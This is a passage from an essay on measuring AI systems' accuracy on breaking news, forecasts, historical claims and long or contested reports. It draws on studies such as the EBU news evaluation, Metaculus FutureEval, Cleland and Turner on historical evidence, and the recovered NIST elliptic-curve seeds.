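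Outdated information was among the most common factual errors. One Copilot answer named Francis as the current pope but also gave the date of his death, 21 April. Another described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake.

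The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers, and they told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which most users would not do. They also did not put the same questions to people for comparison. The assistants were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%. All of these models are now well out of date, but newer ones still make factual mistakes about current affairs. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one such mistake in about 30% of answers.

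### News without an answer key

In the days after an earthquake, the official death toll rises as rescuers find more bodies, and different authorities may publish different totals. The question "How many people have died?" has a true answer, but nobody knows it yet. An examiner can instead ask for the latest official count at noon on a certain day, which has a settled answer but isn't quite what most readers want to know. The assistants in the EBU study struggled with the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake even two months later, when the count had largely stopped changing. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combine articles from different dates into one account.

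A trial that Full Fact began in February 2026 shows how fact-checking creates an answer key for breaking news. Reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check of it, and asked again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. For example, most of the models they asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real.

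After the fact check of the Ryanair picture went online, every model that had been wrong about the picture gave the right answer. Two Gemini models, however, still treated a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission as genuine. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said that he was not the mayor.

The 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate because Full Fact does not give the total number of answers. Google objected that the reporters had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks were already available, so the retest can't show what the website would have answered on the first day. In the cases that improved, the models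 seem to have become accurate because a person had traced the picture and published the result. A system would have to do that tracing itself to be ahead of people on breaking news.

Researchers who don't want to wait can use a news report as the answer key. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from BBC articles in six languages, on the day the articles appeared. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. When the researchers switched off web search, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. That was still well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, because the models could infer many of the answers and some questions were about old facts that happened to be in the news, such as the date when a district of Ankara was created.

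In the same study, accuracy on one day's questions was 16 to 17 percentage points lower on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. Four leading systems that had scored between 88% and 96% scored between 19% and 70% when the researchers added a false detail to the question. People following a breaking story often have a detail wrong, so the test with false details may be closer to ordinary use.

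The answer key was also less reliable than it looks. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, describes a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. It answered 10% and was marked wrong. The BBC may well have been right, but the test showed only that the chatbot disagreed with the article.

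### Scoring a forecast

Predictions have no answer key when people make them either, but the forecaster and the examiner can agree in advance when it will arrive and what will settle it. The usual way to mark them is the Brier score. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes", and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that it rains on four days out of five, and that three forecasters each give the same probability of rain every day:

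| Forecast | Score on each rainy day | Score on the dry day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The forecasters who said 80% and 100% both expected rain every day, and both were wrong once. The one who admitted some doubt has the better score. If the true chance of rain is q, the expected score works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

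The first part is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. The second part doesn't depend on the forecaster. When the chance of rain is 80%, the second part is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and even the most skilled forecaster with the same information can't get an expected score below that.

A low Brier score can therefore mean that the questions were easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of asking whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where a perfect record would not show skill. To measure skill, examiners have to compare forecasters on the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an October 2025 comparison in which the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, scored 0.081. A forecaster would get these scores by always giving the actual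 outcome a probability of about 68% and 72%, respectively.

### AI systems against professional forecasters

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest run by the website Metaculus and open to people and machines. In summer 2025, a fairly simple bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of 551. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup, and AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, which no AI system had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In August, while that contest was still running, de Neufville withdrew a year-old judgement that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville has been working with Preseen and so is not a disinterested judge, but the placings support the change of view.

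A high place in the Cup depends partly on how many questions a forecaster answers, and a bot never gets tired of answering them. The bot that came 37th overall in 2025 was also only 37th among the 51 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. A separate Metaculus series, now called FutureEval, avoids this problem by scoring a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the results so far:

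| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

Metaculus calculates these points from the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so they are not Brier scores. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of 61% when the other side gives it 50%. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to 50.1% against 50%.

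If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equal. The gap of 8.9 points in late 2024 wasn't significant either, so a comparison of this kind can miss a lead of several points. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, presumably because the weaker bots lowered its score.

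This is unusually clean evidence about accuracy. No document contained the outcomes when the forecasters gave their answers, so a model could not have memorized them and neither side could have looked them up. What happened later determined which forecasts were right, regardless of what the professionals had expected.

Forecasters can still copy each other. Another test, ForecastBench, gives entrants the current prediction market price for some questions, and that price is already a good forecast. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a result much like FutureEval's. But *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price they were given. If AI systems and superforecasters both stay close to that price, they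 will get similar scores even if neither has any insight of its own. Equal scores on those questions are therefore weaker evidence of equal skill than the FutureEval result.

### Beyond the next few months

The questions in these contests resolve quickly. Metaculus scheduled its summer tournament to run from May until about the start of September, so its questions could not cover events much more than four months ahead. Testing forecasts for 2046 in the same way would take twenty years, and by then the system that made them would no longer be in use.

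Forecasters who are accurate over a few months may not be accurate over decades. If an outcome depends on ten developments, and a forecaster has an independent 90% chance of being right about each, the chance of getting all ten right is 35%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions declined toward chance about five years out. A more capable system might forecast accurately further ahead, but there is very little evidence yet on whether any does. An examiner can check whether a system's long-range forecasts are consistent with one another, but consistent forecasts can all be wrong.

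Contest questions are also precise, because someone has to write each one so that it will have a definite answer. Metaculus accepts only yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical questions in its bot tournaments. "Will OpenAI file to sell shares to the public before 15 March 2026?" would qualify. A regulator might care more about whether selling shares will make OpenAI less careful, but that question is not precise enough. The contests therefore measure how well AI systems answer questions that people have already made precise.

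Forecasting contests cannot establish what would have happened if someone had made a different choice. Suppose a government is considering a tax cut, and forecasters give the probability that unemployment will exceed 5% with the cut and without it. Only one of those forecasts can be scored, because the government will either cut the tax or not. Even a forecaster who was right about both would not necessarily know what effect the cut has. If governments tend to cut taxes when they expect a recession, unemployment will often be high after a cut even if the cut reduced it. Researchers can avoid this problem when they can assign people at random, as in the Swedish screening trial, but they cannot observe the same national economy both with and without a tax cut.

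## Claims about the past

Historians can't rerun events to test what caused them. For example, nobody can repeat the summer of 1914 without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to see whether war still breaks out. Historians can study only the documents, objects and memories that survive, and once the last record of an event is destroyed, even a more intelligent reader can't recover its contents. Many claims about the past are still easy to check, such as the year of Andrew Johnson's impeachment. How much a superhuman historian could add depends mainly on how much surviving evidence people have not yet found or understood.

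### Do events leave enough evidence?

In 1999 Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, wrote that hypotheses about the remote past are unscientific because no experiment can test them. The philosopher Carol Cleland replied in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001) that events leave far more traces than anyone needs to identify them. A volcanic eruption scatters ash, pumice and lava, and a geologist can infer the eruption from a small part of this debris. Predicting an eruption is much harder because it depends on many conditions. Similarly, a murderer could prevent all the evidence by not firing the gun, but after firing it has to remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin separately. The philosopher David Lewis called this difference between past and future "the asymmetry of overdetermination".

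According to Cleland, scientists who study the past make use of this by proposing several rival explanations and looking for a "smoking gun", a trace that one of them explains better than the others. Before 1980, the suggested causes of the dinosaurs' extinction included disease, climate change, volcanoes and a meteorite. Geologists then found large amounts of iridium in rock from the time of the extinction. Iridium is rare at the Earth's surface but common in meteors and deep inside the Earth, which pointed to a meteorite or volcanoes. The same rock also contained more shocked quartz than any known volcanic process could have made. Geologists still had to show that the dinosaurs died out quickly and at around the time of the impact.

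The philosopher Derek Turner was more pessimistic in *Making Prehistory* (2007). He compared natural processes to a criminal who removes clues from the scene. Fossilization, for example, destroys a great deal of information, so scientists already have reason to expect that they will never answer some questions. Turner called these cases of "local underdetermination", in which two rival hypotheses fit all the available evidence equally well, neither is simpler or explains more, and background science gives some reason to think that no future evidence will decide between them.

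A simple model shows how Cleland and Turner can both be right. Suppose that a chronicle states whether a king signed a treaty. Each scribe copies the previous scribe's version, with a 5% chance of reversing the statement. After n copies, the chance that the latest version is right is

½ + ½ × 0.9ⁿ

The chance that a copy is right is 67% after 10 copies and 50.3% after 50. A reader who has only the fiftieth copy, and no other reason to favour either answer, can do no better than 50.3%, however intelligent that reader is. If 101 monasteries each made their own series of copies from the original, their errors would be independent. A majority of the final versions would then be right more than 99.9% of the time after 10 copies, but only about 52% of the time after 50. Redundant traces can make up for a lot of decay, but not an unlimited amount. *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (Turner,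 2015) mentions a general theorem of this kind by Elliott Sober and Mike Steel, which shows that information about the past decays exponentially under certain conditions.

*Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* (Cleland, 2011) argues that the world probably contains many smoking guns that nobody has noticed. If that is right, a superhuman AI that had read everything might notice them and could discover a great deal about the past. If Turner is right, it would also meet many questions on which it could only guess. It would then be better than human historians partly because it recognized these questions and declined to answer them, where a human might tell a convincing story.

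### A lost bet

Turner gave the colour of dinosaurs as an example of a permanently lost fact. In 2008, Jakob Vinther and colleagues showed that fossil feathers can preserve melanosomes, tiny pigment-containing structures whose shape varies with colour. Two years later, another team reported that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* probably had chestnut or reddish-brown stripes along its tail. Scientists had known of fossil feathers since 1861, but nobody before Vinther had thought to look for melanosomes in them.

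Turner's later paper is about how the prediction went wrong. It distinguishes betting that scientists will not answer a question with their current methods from betting that no method will ever answer it. The first kind of bet would have won on dinosaur colours. Turner still thinks some bets of the second kind are safe, such as that nobody will ever know exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the meteorite struck, or whether it rained on a particular spot 3,000 years ago. Turner also denies that one success justifies general optimism, partly because each answer raises finer questions. For example, scientists may know the colour of an adult *Sinosauropteryx* but not of its hatchlings.

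Adrian Currie (2018), in *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, is more hopeful. Currie calls geologists, palaeontologists and archaeologists "methodological omnivores" because they use whatever techniques help them learn from the evidence. Palaeontologists have described a new species of platypus from a single fossil tooth. There is even more reason for optimism about a system that has mastered every relevant technique and language. But even that system would need evidence, and Turner's tyrannosaurs left almost nothing that bears on their exact number.

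I think Turner is right that philosophers cannot settle by reasoning alone how much of the past is recoverable. The amount of surviving evidence differs from question to question, and we can only find out how much there is by looking for it.

### Four questions about 1914

Cleland's main examples are physical events, which leave traces whether or not anyone wants them to. Human history also involves desires and purposes, which may leave no trace unless somebody writes them down. Cleland notes that explanations of human history are usually narratives, which have "a significant fictional component" because so much about the events in between is unknown. Questions about the outbreak of the First World War therefore vary widely in difficulty.

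| Kind of claim | Example | What could count as a check |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914 | Documents of the time from several countries |
| Motive | Germany's leaders backed Austria-Hungary because they preferred a war with Russia now to one later | Private papers from before the decision, and successful predictions about papers not yet read |
| Cause | Germany's support for Austria-Hungary was the main cause of the wider war | Documents for each step in the chain, and comparison with similar crises |
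| What would have happened otherwise | Without the assassination, Europe would have avoided a general war until at least 1920 | Only checks on the assumptions behind the answer |

The date of the declaration is about as certain as anything in history, so a superhuman historian could not give a better answer. Governments on both sides recorded it, newspapers printed it, and enemies had no reason to agree on a false date.

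Motives leave far fewer traces, and people may have altered those traces. Kurt Riezler, a close adviser to the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, kept a diary, but historians dispute whether Riezler later reworked the entries for July 1914. A list of war aims prepared for Bethmann Hollweg in September 1914 is good evidence of what the German government wanted a few weeks into the war, but weaker evidence of why it had risked war in July.

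An examiner could test a system's understanding of motives by holding back some letters, asking the system for probabilities about what they say, and scoring these as forecasts are scored. The letters would have to be absent from its training text, so unpublished or undeciphered ones would be best. A single failed prediction would be weak evidence, and a long series of predictions would be much better. Cleland describes how the palaeontologist Peter Ward looked in Spain for ammonites (extinct relatives of the squid) just below the layer that marks the dinosaurs' extinction. He found none there but later found them in France. Similarly, a letter that a system wrongly seems to have predicted may have burned or may be in another archive.

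Historians can check many of the steps in a causal account. Documents show that Russia ordered general mobilization on 30 July 1914 and Germany followed on 1 August, but not how much each step contributed to the war. The Balkan crises of 1908–09 and 1912–13 ended without a general war, but they differed from the 1914 crisis in too many ways for historians to isolate one cause. An AI system could get every step right and still be unable to prove that it had found the main cause, even if everyone agreed on what "main" meant.

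Claims about what would have happened otherwise become harder to verify the further they extend past the event that is changed. If Gavrilo Princip's shots had missed, Franz Ferdinand would very probably have been alive that evening. Whether Europe would have stayed at peace until 1920 depends on thousands of later decisions that nobody ever had to make. A powerful AI system might simulate them, but a simulation only works out what follows from its assumptions. Cleland gives the example of early climate simulations of a completely frozen Earth, which suggested that nothing could have thawed it. The modellers had left out volcanoes, which would have kept releasing carbon dioxide and warming the planet. They could compare their result with the present Earth, which is not frozen. If a simulation of 1914 left out something just as important, there would be no real outcome to compare it with.

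### The seeds of the elliptic curves

In October 2026 an AI system settled a historical question that the people involved could no longer answer. The question was about the elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000, which computers across the internet use for encryption and digital signatures. Each curve comes with a "seed", an apparently arbitrary string of 160 zeros and ones, which a scrambling function called SHA-1 turns into part of the curve's formula. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and some people suspected that it had tried many until it found a curve with a secret weakness.

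Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes the best account available until then, which came from memory. According to that account, Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, produced the seeds by scrambling a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Nobody remembered the exact words, not even Bob Reiter, the colleague who wrote the code. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered a reward for finding the lost sentences.

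The sentences seem never to have existed. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes the method:

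1. Take the current time, as the number of seconds since the start of 1970.
2. Use it as the starting number for drand48, a generator that is standard on many computers.
3. Produce one byte at a time, and try each run of 20 bytes as a seed.
4. Reject the seed if the resulting curve does not meet the technical requirements, and otherwise keep it.

The output of drand48 looks random, but each step follows from the last by a fixed rule:

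next state = (25,214,903,917 × current state + 11) mod 2⁴⁸

"Mod 2⁴⁸" means the remainder after dividing by 2⁴⁸, so a state has at most 48 binary digits. A seed has 160, more than three times as many as a state needs. In Cleland's terms, the seed overdetermines its cause, since part of it would be enough to identify the state that produced it. Human Coders News' *Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (2026) says that Claude recognized the generator from a pattern in the leading binary digits, then recovered its internal state with LLL, a standard algorithm for such problems.

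Anyone can now check the answer. For P-256, one of the main curves, the starting number is 871,696,354, which represents 01:52:34 Greenwich time on 16 August 1997. If the clock was right, it was Friday evening at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland. A program that starts from this number and follows the steps above reaches the published seed on the 1,842nd try. Valsorda confirmed this with a separate program, and the method also reproduces the seeds of the other four curves in the same family.

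The match could not realistically be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and the first 10,000 tries for each second give about 6 × 10¹¹ possible seeds. A 20-byte string has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values. If someone had made the P-256 seed in another way, the chance of it appearing among those tries would be about one in 2 × 10³⁶. The starting number is therefore a certificate that people can accept without trusting Claude, Anthropic or the NSA.

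The result also makes a hidden weakness much less plausible. Cryptographers had described a hypothetical attack that needed about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed, or roughly 10²¹ options. Valsorda calculates that someone who could choose any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable curves, would have had barely 30 bits, or about a billion options.

The method produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the rest. Valsorda suggests that a bug may be the reason. Owen (2026) adds in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that one seed from another family of curves remains unexplained.

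The people who told the story about the joke had been close to the work and had no obvious reason to lie. Valsorda comments that "memory can play tricks on everyone". A historian would normally rate their testimony highly, yet the published seeds turned out to be better evidence. The seeds had been public for 26 years, and anyone who guessed the right generator and how it was used could have searched every second of 1997 and 1998 on an ordinary computer within hours. People lacked the right hypothesis, and the remembered joke probably kept them looking for the wrong thing. It may have helped that nobody told Claude about the joke, though one case can't establish that.

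### Ciphers and damaged documents

Old letters in cipher are also records that exist but that nobody can read. In autumn 2026 Carter Church, an engineer who knew very little about codebreaking or the period, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) says that the model worked from one blurry scan of a reproduction in a 1969 French Army journal, and that it transcribed the symbols and broke the code, tasks normally done by different specialists. Church went over the result for several evenings and asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Tomokiyo said in October that people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September.

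A long enough decipherment is largely its own check, because a wrong key nearly always produces nonsense. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how long the text has to be:

length needed ≈ log₂(number of possible keys) / redundancy per letter

The redundancy measures how predictable the language is, and for English it is about 3.2 bits per letter. If each letter of the alphabet has its own fixed symbol, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, or 88 bits. The length needed is then 88 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. In a much shorter message, several sensible readings will fit, and a superhuman codebreaker could not tell from the text alone which was right. Many historical ciphers also have symbols for whole words or names, and solving them takes far more text. If the symbol for a general appears only once, it may be impossible to tell which general it means. Tomokiyo expects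 some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because too little related material survives.

Deciphering a letter correctly reveals its contents, but not whether they are true. The 1809 letter gives the positions of French and allied troops, but its author may have been misinformed.

AI is also making other records readable. In June 2026 researchers in Italy announced the first complete virtual unrolling of a Herculaneum scroll, a treatise on ethics that the eruption of Vesuvius turned to charcoal in AD 79. In Paris, a system has transcribed 14,600 pages from the medieval archives of Notre Dame, which would have taken several decades by hand. It recognizes 88% to 94% of characters correctly. If the errors were independent, it would get every letter of a six-letter word right between 46% and 69% of the time. A reader can often correct an ordinary word from its context, but not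 a name or a sum of money, so historians still have to check those against the original page.

### What models know about history

In 2024 researchers published Hist-LLM, a test based on the Seshat Global History Databank. Seshat contains about 36,000 pieces of information on 600 societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. They asked seven language models whether a given society had a certain feature, such as a type of armour. The four answer choices were present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. One wrong answer placed scale armour in Egypt about 1,500 years too early.

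The models did better on earlier periods than on later ones. The more advanced models did best on the Americas and worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. Maria del Rio-Chanona, one of the researchers, suggested that models extrapolate from well-known cases when their training data contains little about a society. A good score on questions about Europe in 1914 is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate about the medieval Pacific.

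Some of the models' mistakes may also have been reasonable disagreements. "Inferred absent" means that experts concluded from indirect evidence that a feature did not exist, and a model that disagrees may be right.

HistBench, a 2025 set of 414 questions, tested research skills such as reading manuscripts and tracing sources. GPT-4o answered 18.6% correctly, and an agent built on the same model with tools for historical work answered 27.5%. All of these models are now well out of date. Current ones would almost certainly do much better on Seshat's questions too, because models have improved so much at recalling stable facts. But a single overall score can hide large differences in accuracy between regions.

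### When the categories change

A claim can also be "historically contingent" in the sense that its truth depends on the conventions of a period. In 1840, for example, astronomers usually counted eleven planets, including Ceres, Pallas, Juno and Vesta, which astronomers now class as a dwarf planet and three asteroids. By the current definition, there were eight planets in 1840, because the other seven still qualify and so does Neptune, which nobody identified until 1846.

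The difference between seven and eight planets comes from a discovery, while the difference between seven and eleven comes from a change of definition. Pluto's status changed only because of a definition. It was officially a planet until 2006, when the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excluded it. A more intelligent system could have predicted Neptune from its effect on the orbit of Uranus, as two astronomers did, but it could not have deduced in 1840 how the Union would define "planet" in 2006.

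Even the date of the declaration of war on Serbia depends on which calendar is used. In 1914 Russia still used the Julian calendar, which was 13 days behind the Gregorian calendar, so a Russian newspaper would have given the date as 15 July. A system that copied that date without naming the calendar would be wrong by nearly two weeks.

In these examples a system can be accurate by stating which definition or calendar it is using. Medical diagnoses are harder. A doctor who diagnosed Asperger's disorder in 2005 could have been right by the American psychiatric manual of the time, but the 2013 edition merged that category into autism spectrum disorder. Finding out whether autism has become more common since 1990 requires applying one definition to patients then and now. But doctors in 1990 recorded what mattered under the definition they used, and may not have noted the symptoms that a modern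 one requires. A superhuman system could apply the modern definition perfectly and still be unable to classify a patient whose doctor never recorded those symptoms.

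## Complex and contested claims

An account of how the First World War began may contain hundreds of claims about dates, names, motives and causes. An AI system could get nearly all of them right and still give the reader a false picture by omitting something important or drawing a conclusion that the true claims do not support. People may also agree on every claim and still dispute the conclusion.

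### Many claims at once

Suppose that a system writes a report of 200 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that the whole report is free of error is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134

or about 13%. On average such a report contains two errors. A person who is right 98% of the time would make four, and would produce a perfect report less than 2% of the time. The system makes half as many mistakes as the person, but anyone who needs a report without errors will usually be disappointed by both. For a 95% chance of no errors at all, the system would have to be right about 99.97% of its claims.

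Errors are often not independent. Suppose the 200 claims come from 40 sources, five from each, and the system goes wrong only by misreading a whole source, which happens 1% of the time. Each claim still has a 99% chance of being true, and the average report still has two errors. But the errors now come five at a time, so the chance of a report with no errors rises to 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%.

The philosopher D. C. Makinson described a related puzzle, the paradox of the preface, in 1965. Someone who writes a careful book has good reason to believe every sentence in it, but also to believe that some errors remain and to apologize for them in the preface. These beliefs can't all be true, though each seems reasonable. Similarly, a reader can sensibly trust each claim in a system's report and still expect the report to be wrong somewhere.

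An error can do more damage when other claims depend on it. One wrong date in a list of 200 birthdays affects only that entry, but a mistake in an argument where each step relies on the one before can undermine the conclusion.

### Splitting a text into claims

Most automatic checks of long answers, including FActScore and SAFE, split the text into short claims and report the share that the evidence supports. VERISCORE also leaves out statements that nobody could verify, such as advice.

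A text doesn't contain a fixed number of claims. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, September 2026), a study of how to check scientific peer reviews, compared three programs for splitting reviews into claims. The programs extracted 739, 923 and 2,464 claims. How a program splits a text can change the text's score. If a text has one true sentence and one false one, and the program divides the true one into four claims but leaves the false one whole, the text scores 80% instead of 50%.

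Splitting a text into claims also misses what the text leaves out. For example, an account might read: "In February 1868 the House of Representatives impeached Andrew Johnson. Most of the charges concerned Johnson's dismissal of the Secretary of War. Johnson left the White House in March 1869." Every claim is true, so the account would score 100%. But it omits that the Senate acquitted Johnson in May 1868 and that he served out his term, so many readers would wrongly conclude that Congress had removed him from office.

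Wei and colleagues, who built SAFE, tried to discourage omissions by also giving credit for the number of supported facts, up to a target K:

recall = min(supported facts / K, 1)

With a target of 64, an answer with 64 supported facts gets full credit regardless of which facts they are, so Johnson's acquittal counts no more than his height. The measure therefore penalizes short answers more than misleading ones.

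Emphasis causes similar problems. A biography could contain no false claims and still spend nine paragraphs on a politician's parking fine and one sentence on their forty years in office.

An assistant can also make mistakes in how it connects facts. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide that accompanied the EBU and BBC study of AI assistants, lists errors of chronology, cause and scope separately from invented facts. An assistant could report two events correctly but wrongly imply that one caused the other. A checker could treat that causal link as another claim, but causal claims are often the hardest in the text to verify.

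Some misleading health claims cite a real study but draw the wrong conclusion from it, for example by presenting results from mice as proof that a drug works in people. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested three language models on 84 false claims that misrepresented the studies they cited. GPT-5 rejected 75% of the claims when given the full study and detailed instructions, but only 33% with shorter instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 never rejected more than 45%. Because all the claims were false, the test does not show how often the models would reject a sound one.

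### Finding the evidence and using it

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also tested whether models can check reviewers' claims against the paper under review. They took 800 claims from reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences in 2024. Each model labeled every claim as supported by the paper, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine. The models were OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

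The models did well on simple claims that the researchers took from the papers. With the full paper to read, o4-mini labelled 87% of these correctly. On 300 hand-labelled claims from reviewers, no model with the full paper scored above 38%, while always answering "partially supported" would have scored 36%.

The answer key may explain some of this failure. The hand-made labels closely match a set based on online discussions in which authors answered their reviewers, which the models did not see. Authors also have an interest in disputing criticism. Two AI labellers, with a person to settle their differences, judged all 800 claims from the discussions and then from the papers, and the two sets of labels agreed on only 175 claims. The low scores are therefore better evidence that reviewers' claims are hard to settle from the paper alone than that the models read badly.

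A system that gives a wrong verdict may have failed to find the evidence or misjudged the evidence it found. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) examines which of these happened when one fairly small model checked 293 claims. At first, the model worked with small collections of passages in which the right evidence was easy to find. The system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence either supported or refuted. In 33 of those cases, it had all the evidence that the human annotators had used.

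The model abstained in 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18, it gave a verdict, but automatic rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts overturned it. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model found the right sentence and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but then entered its verdict as "supported". A rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another rule, meant to detect reported speech, wrongly treated "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" as a verb.

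Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when the model had to search much larger collections, including the whole of Wikipedia. On the Wikipedia claims, nearly all the loss came from those for which "not enough information" was the right answer. The model gave that answer for 49 of 65 such claims with the small collections, but for only 14 with the large ones. Once it could find pages on the same subject, it usually gave a definite verdict that the pages did not justify.

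Size alone did not solve the problem, though larger models might do better. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models, one of them more than ten times as large as the first, the same claims and evidence. Depending on the model, 8% to 38% of the claims that the answer key marked as supported or refuted were answered "not enough information". The researchers did not confirm that the evidence was complete in this part of the study, so some of those answers may have been reasonable.

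### Why informed people disagree

A contested claim is one that informed people disagree about. Whether an AI system could judge it more accurately than they do depends on why they disagree.

Some claims are contested because evidence is missing. Scientists and intelligence agencies have disagreed about whether the virus that causes Covid-19 first reached people from animals or through a laboratory accident in Wuhan. The question has a definite answer, and both sides broadly agree on what would help settle it, such as records of the earliest patients, samples from animals on sale in the city and the laboratory's files. Much of this evidence has never become public. By early 2025 US agencies were divided between the two explanations, and most held their view with low confidence.

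An AI system could be more accurate than people here, in the ordinary sense of the word. It might notice evidence that everyone has overlooked, as Claude did with the elliptic-curve seeds, or give a probability that better fits the known evidence. Even if the missing files were found, examiners could not confirm from this case alone that a probability was well judged. They would need to check the system's probabilities across many such disputes that later evidence had resolved.

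People with the same evidence can also disagree about method. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

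A system could do better than the typical team by testing the methods on simulated data that contain an effect of known size, to see which methods recover it. But some of the teams were in effect answering different questions. Defenders may collect more red cards than other players, so a team that compares defenders only with defenders is estimating something different from a team that compares all players. Part of being more accurate here would be recognizing that both estimates can be right.

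Other disagreements are about words. People can clear up some of them by choosing a definition, as astronomers did with "planet". In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that this will not work for words such as "democracy", "art" and "social justice", whose use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". According to Gallie, these words share several features:

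- They express approval of some achievement.
- The achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably rank the parts differently.
- What counts as the achievement can change as circumstances do.
- Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and defends its own use against theirs.

Gallie added that the rival uses must descend from a common model that all sides respect, and that competition between them may help develop what they value in it. Otherwise people might be using one word for two unrelated things.

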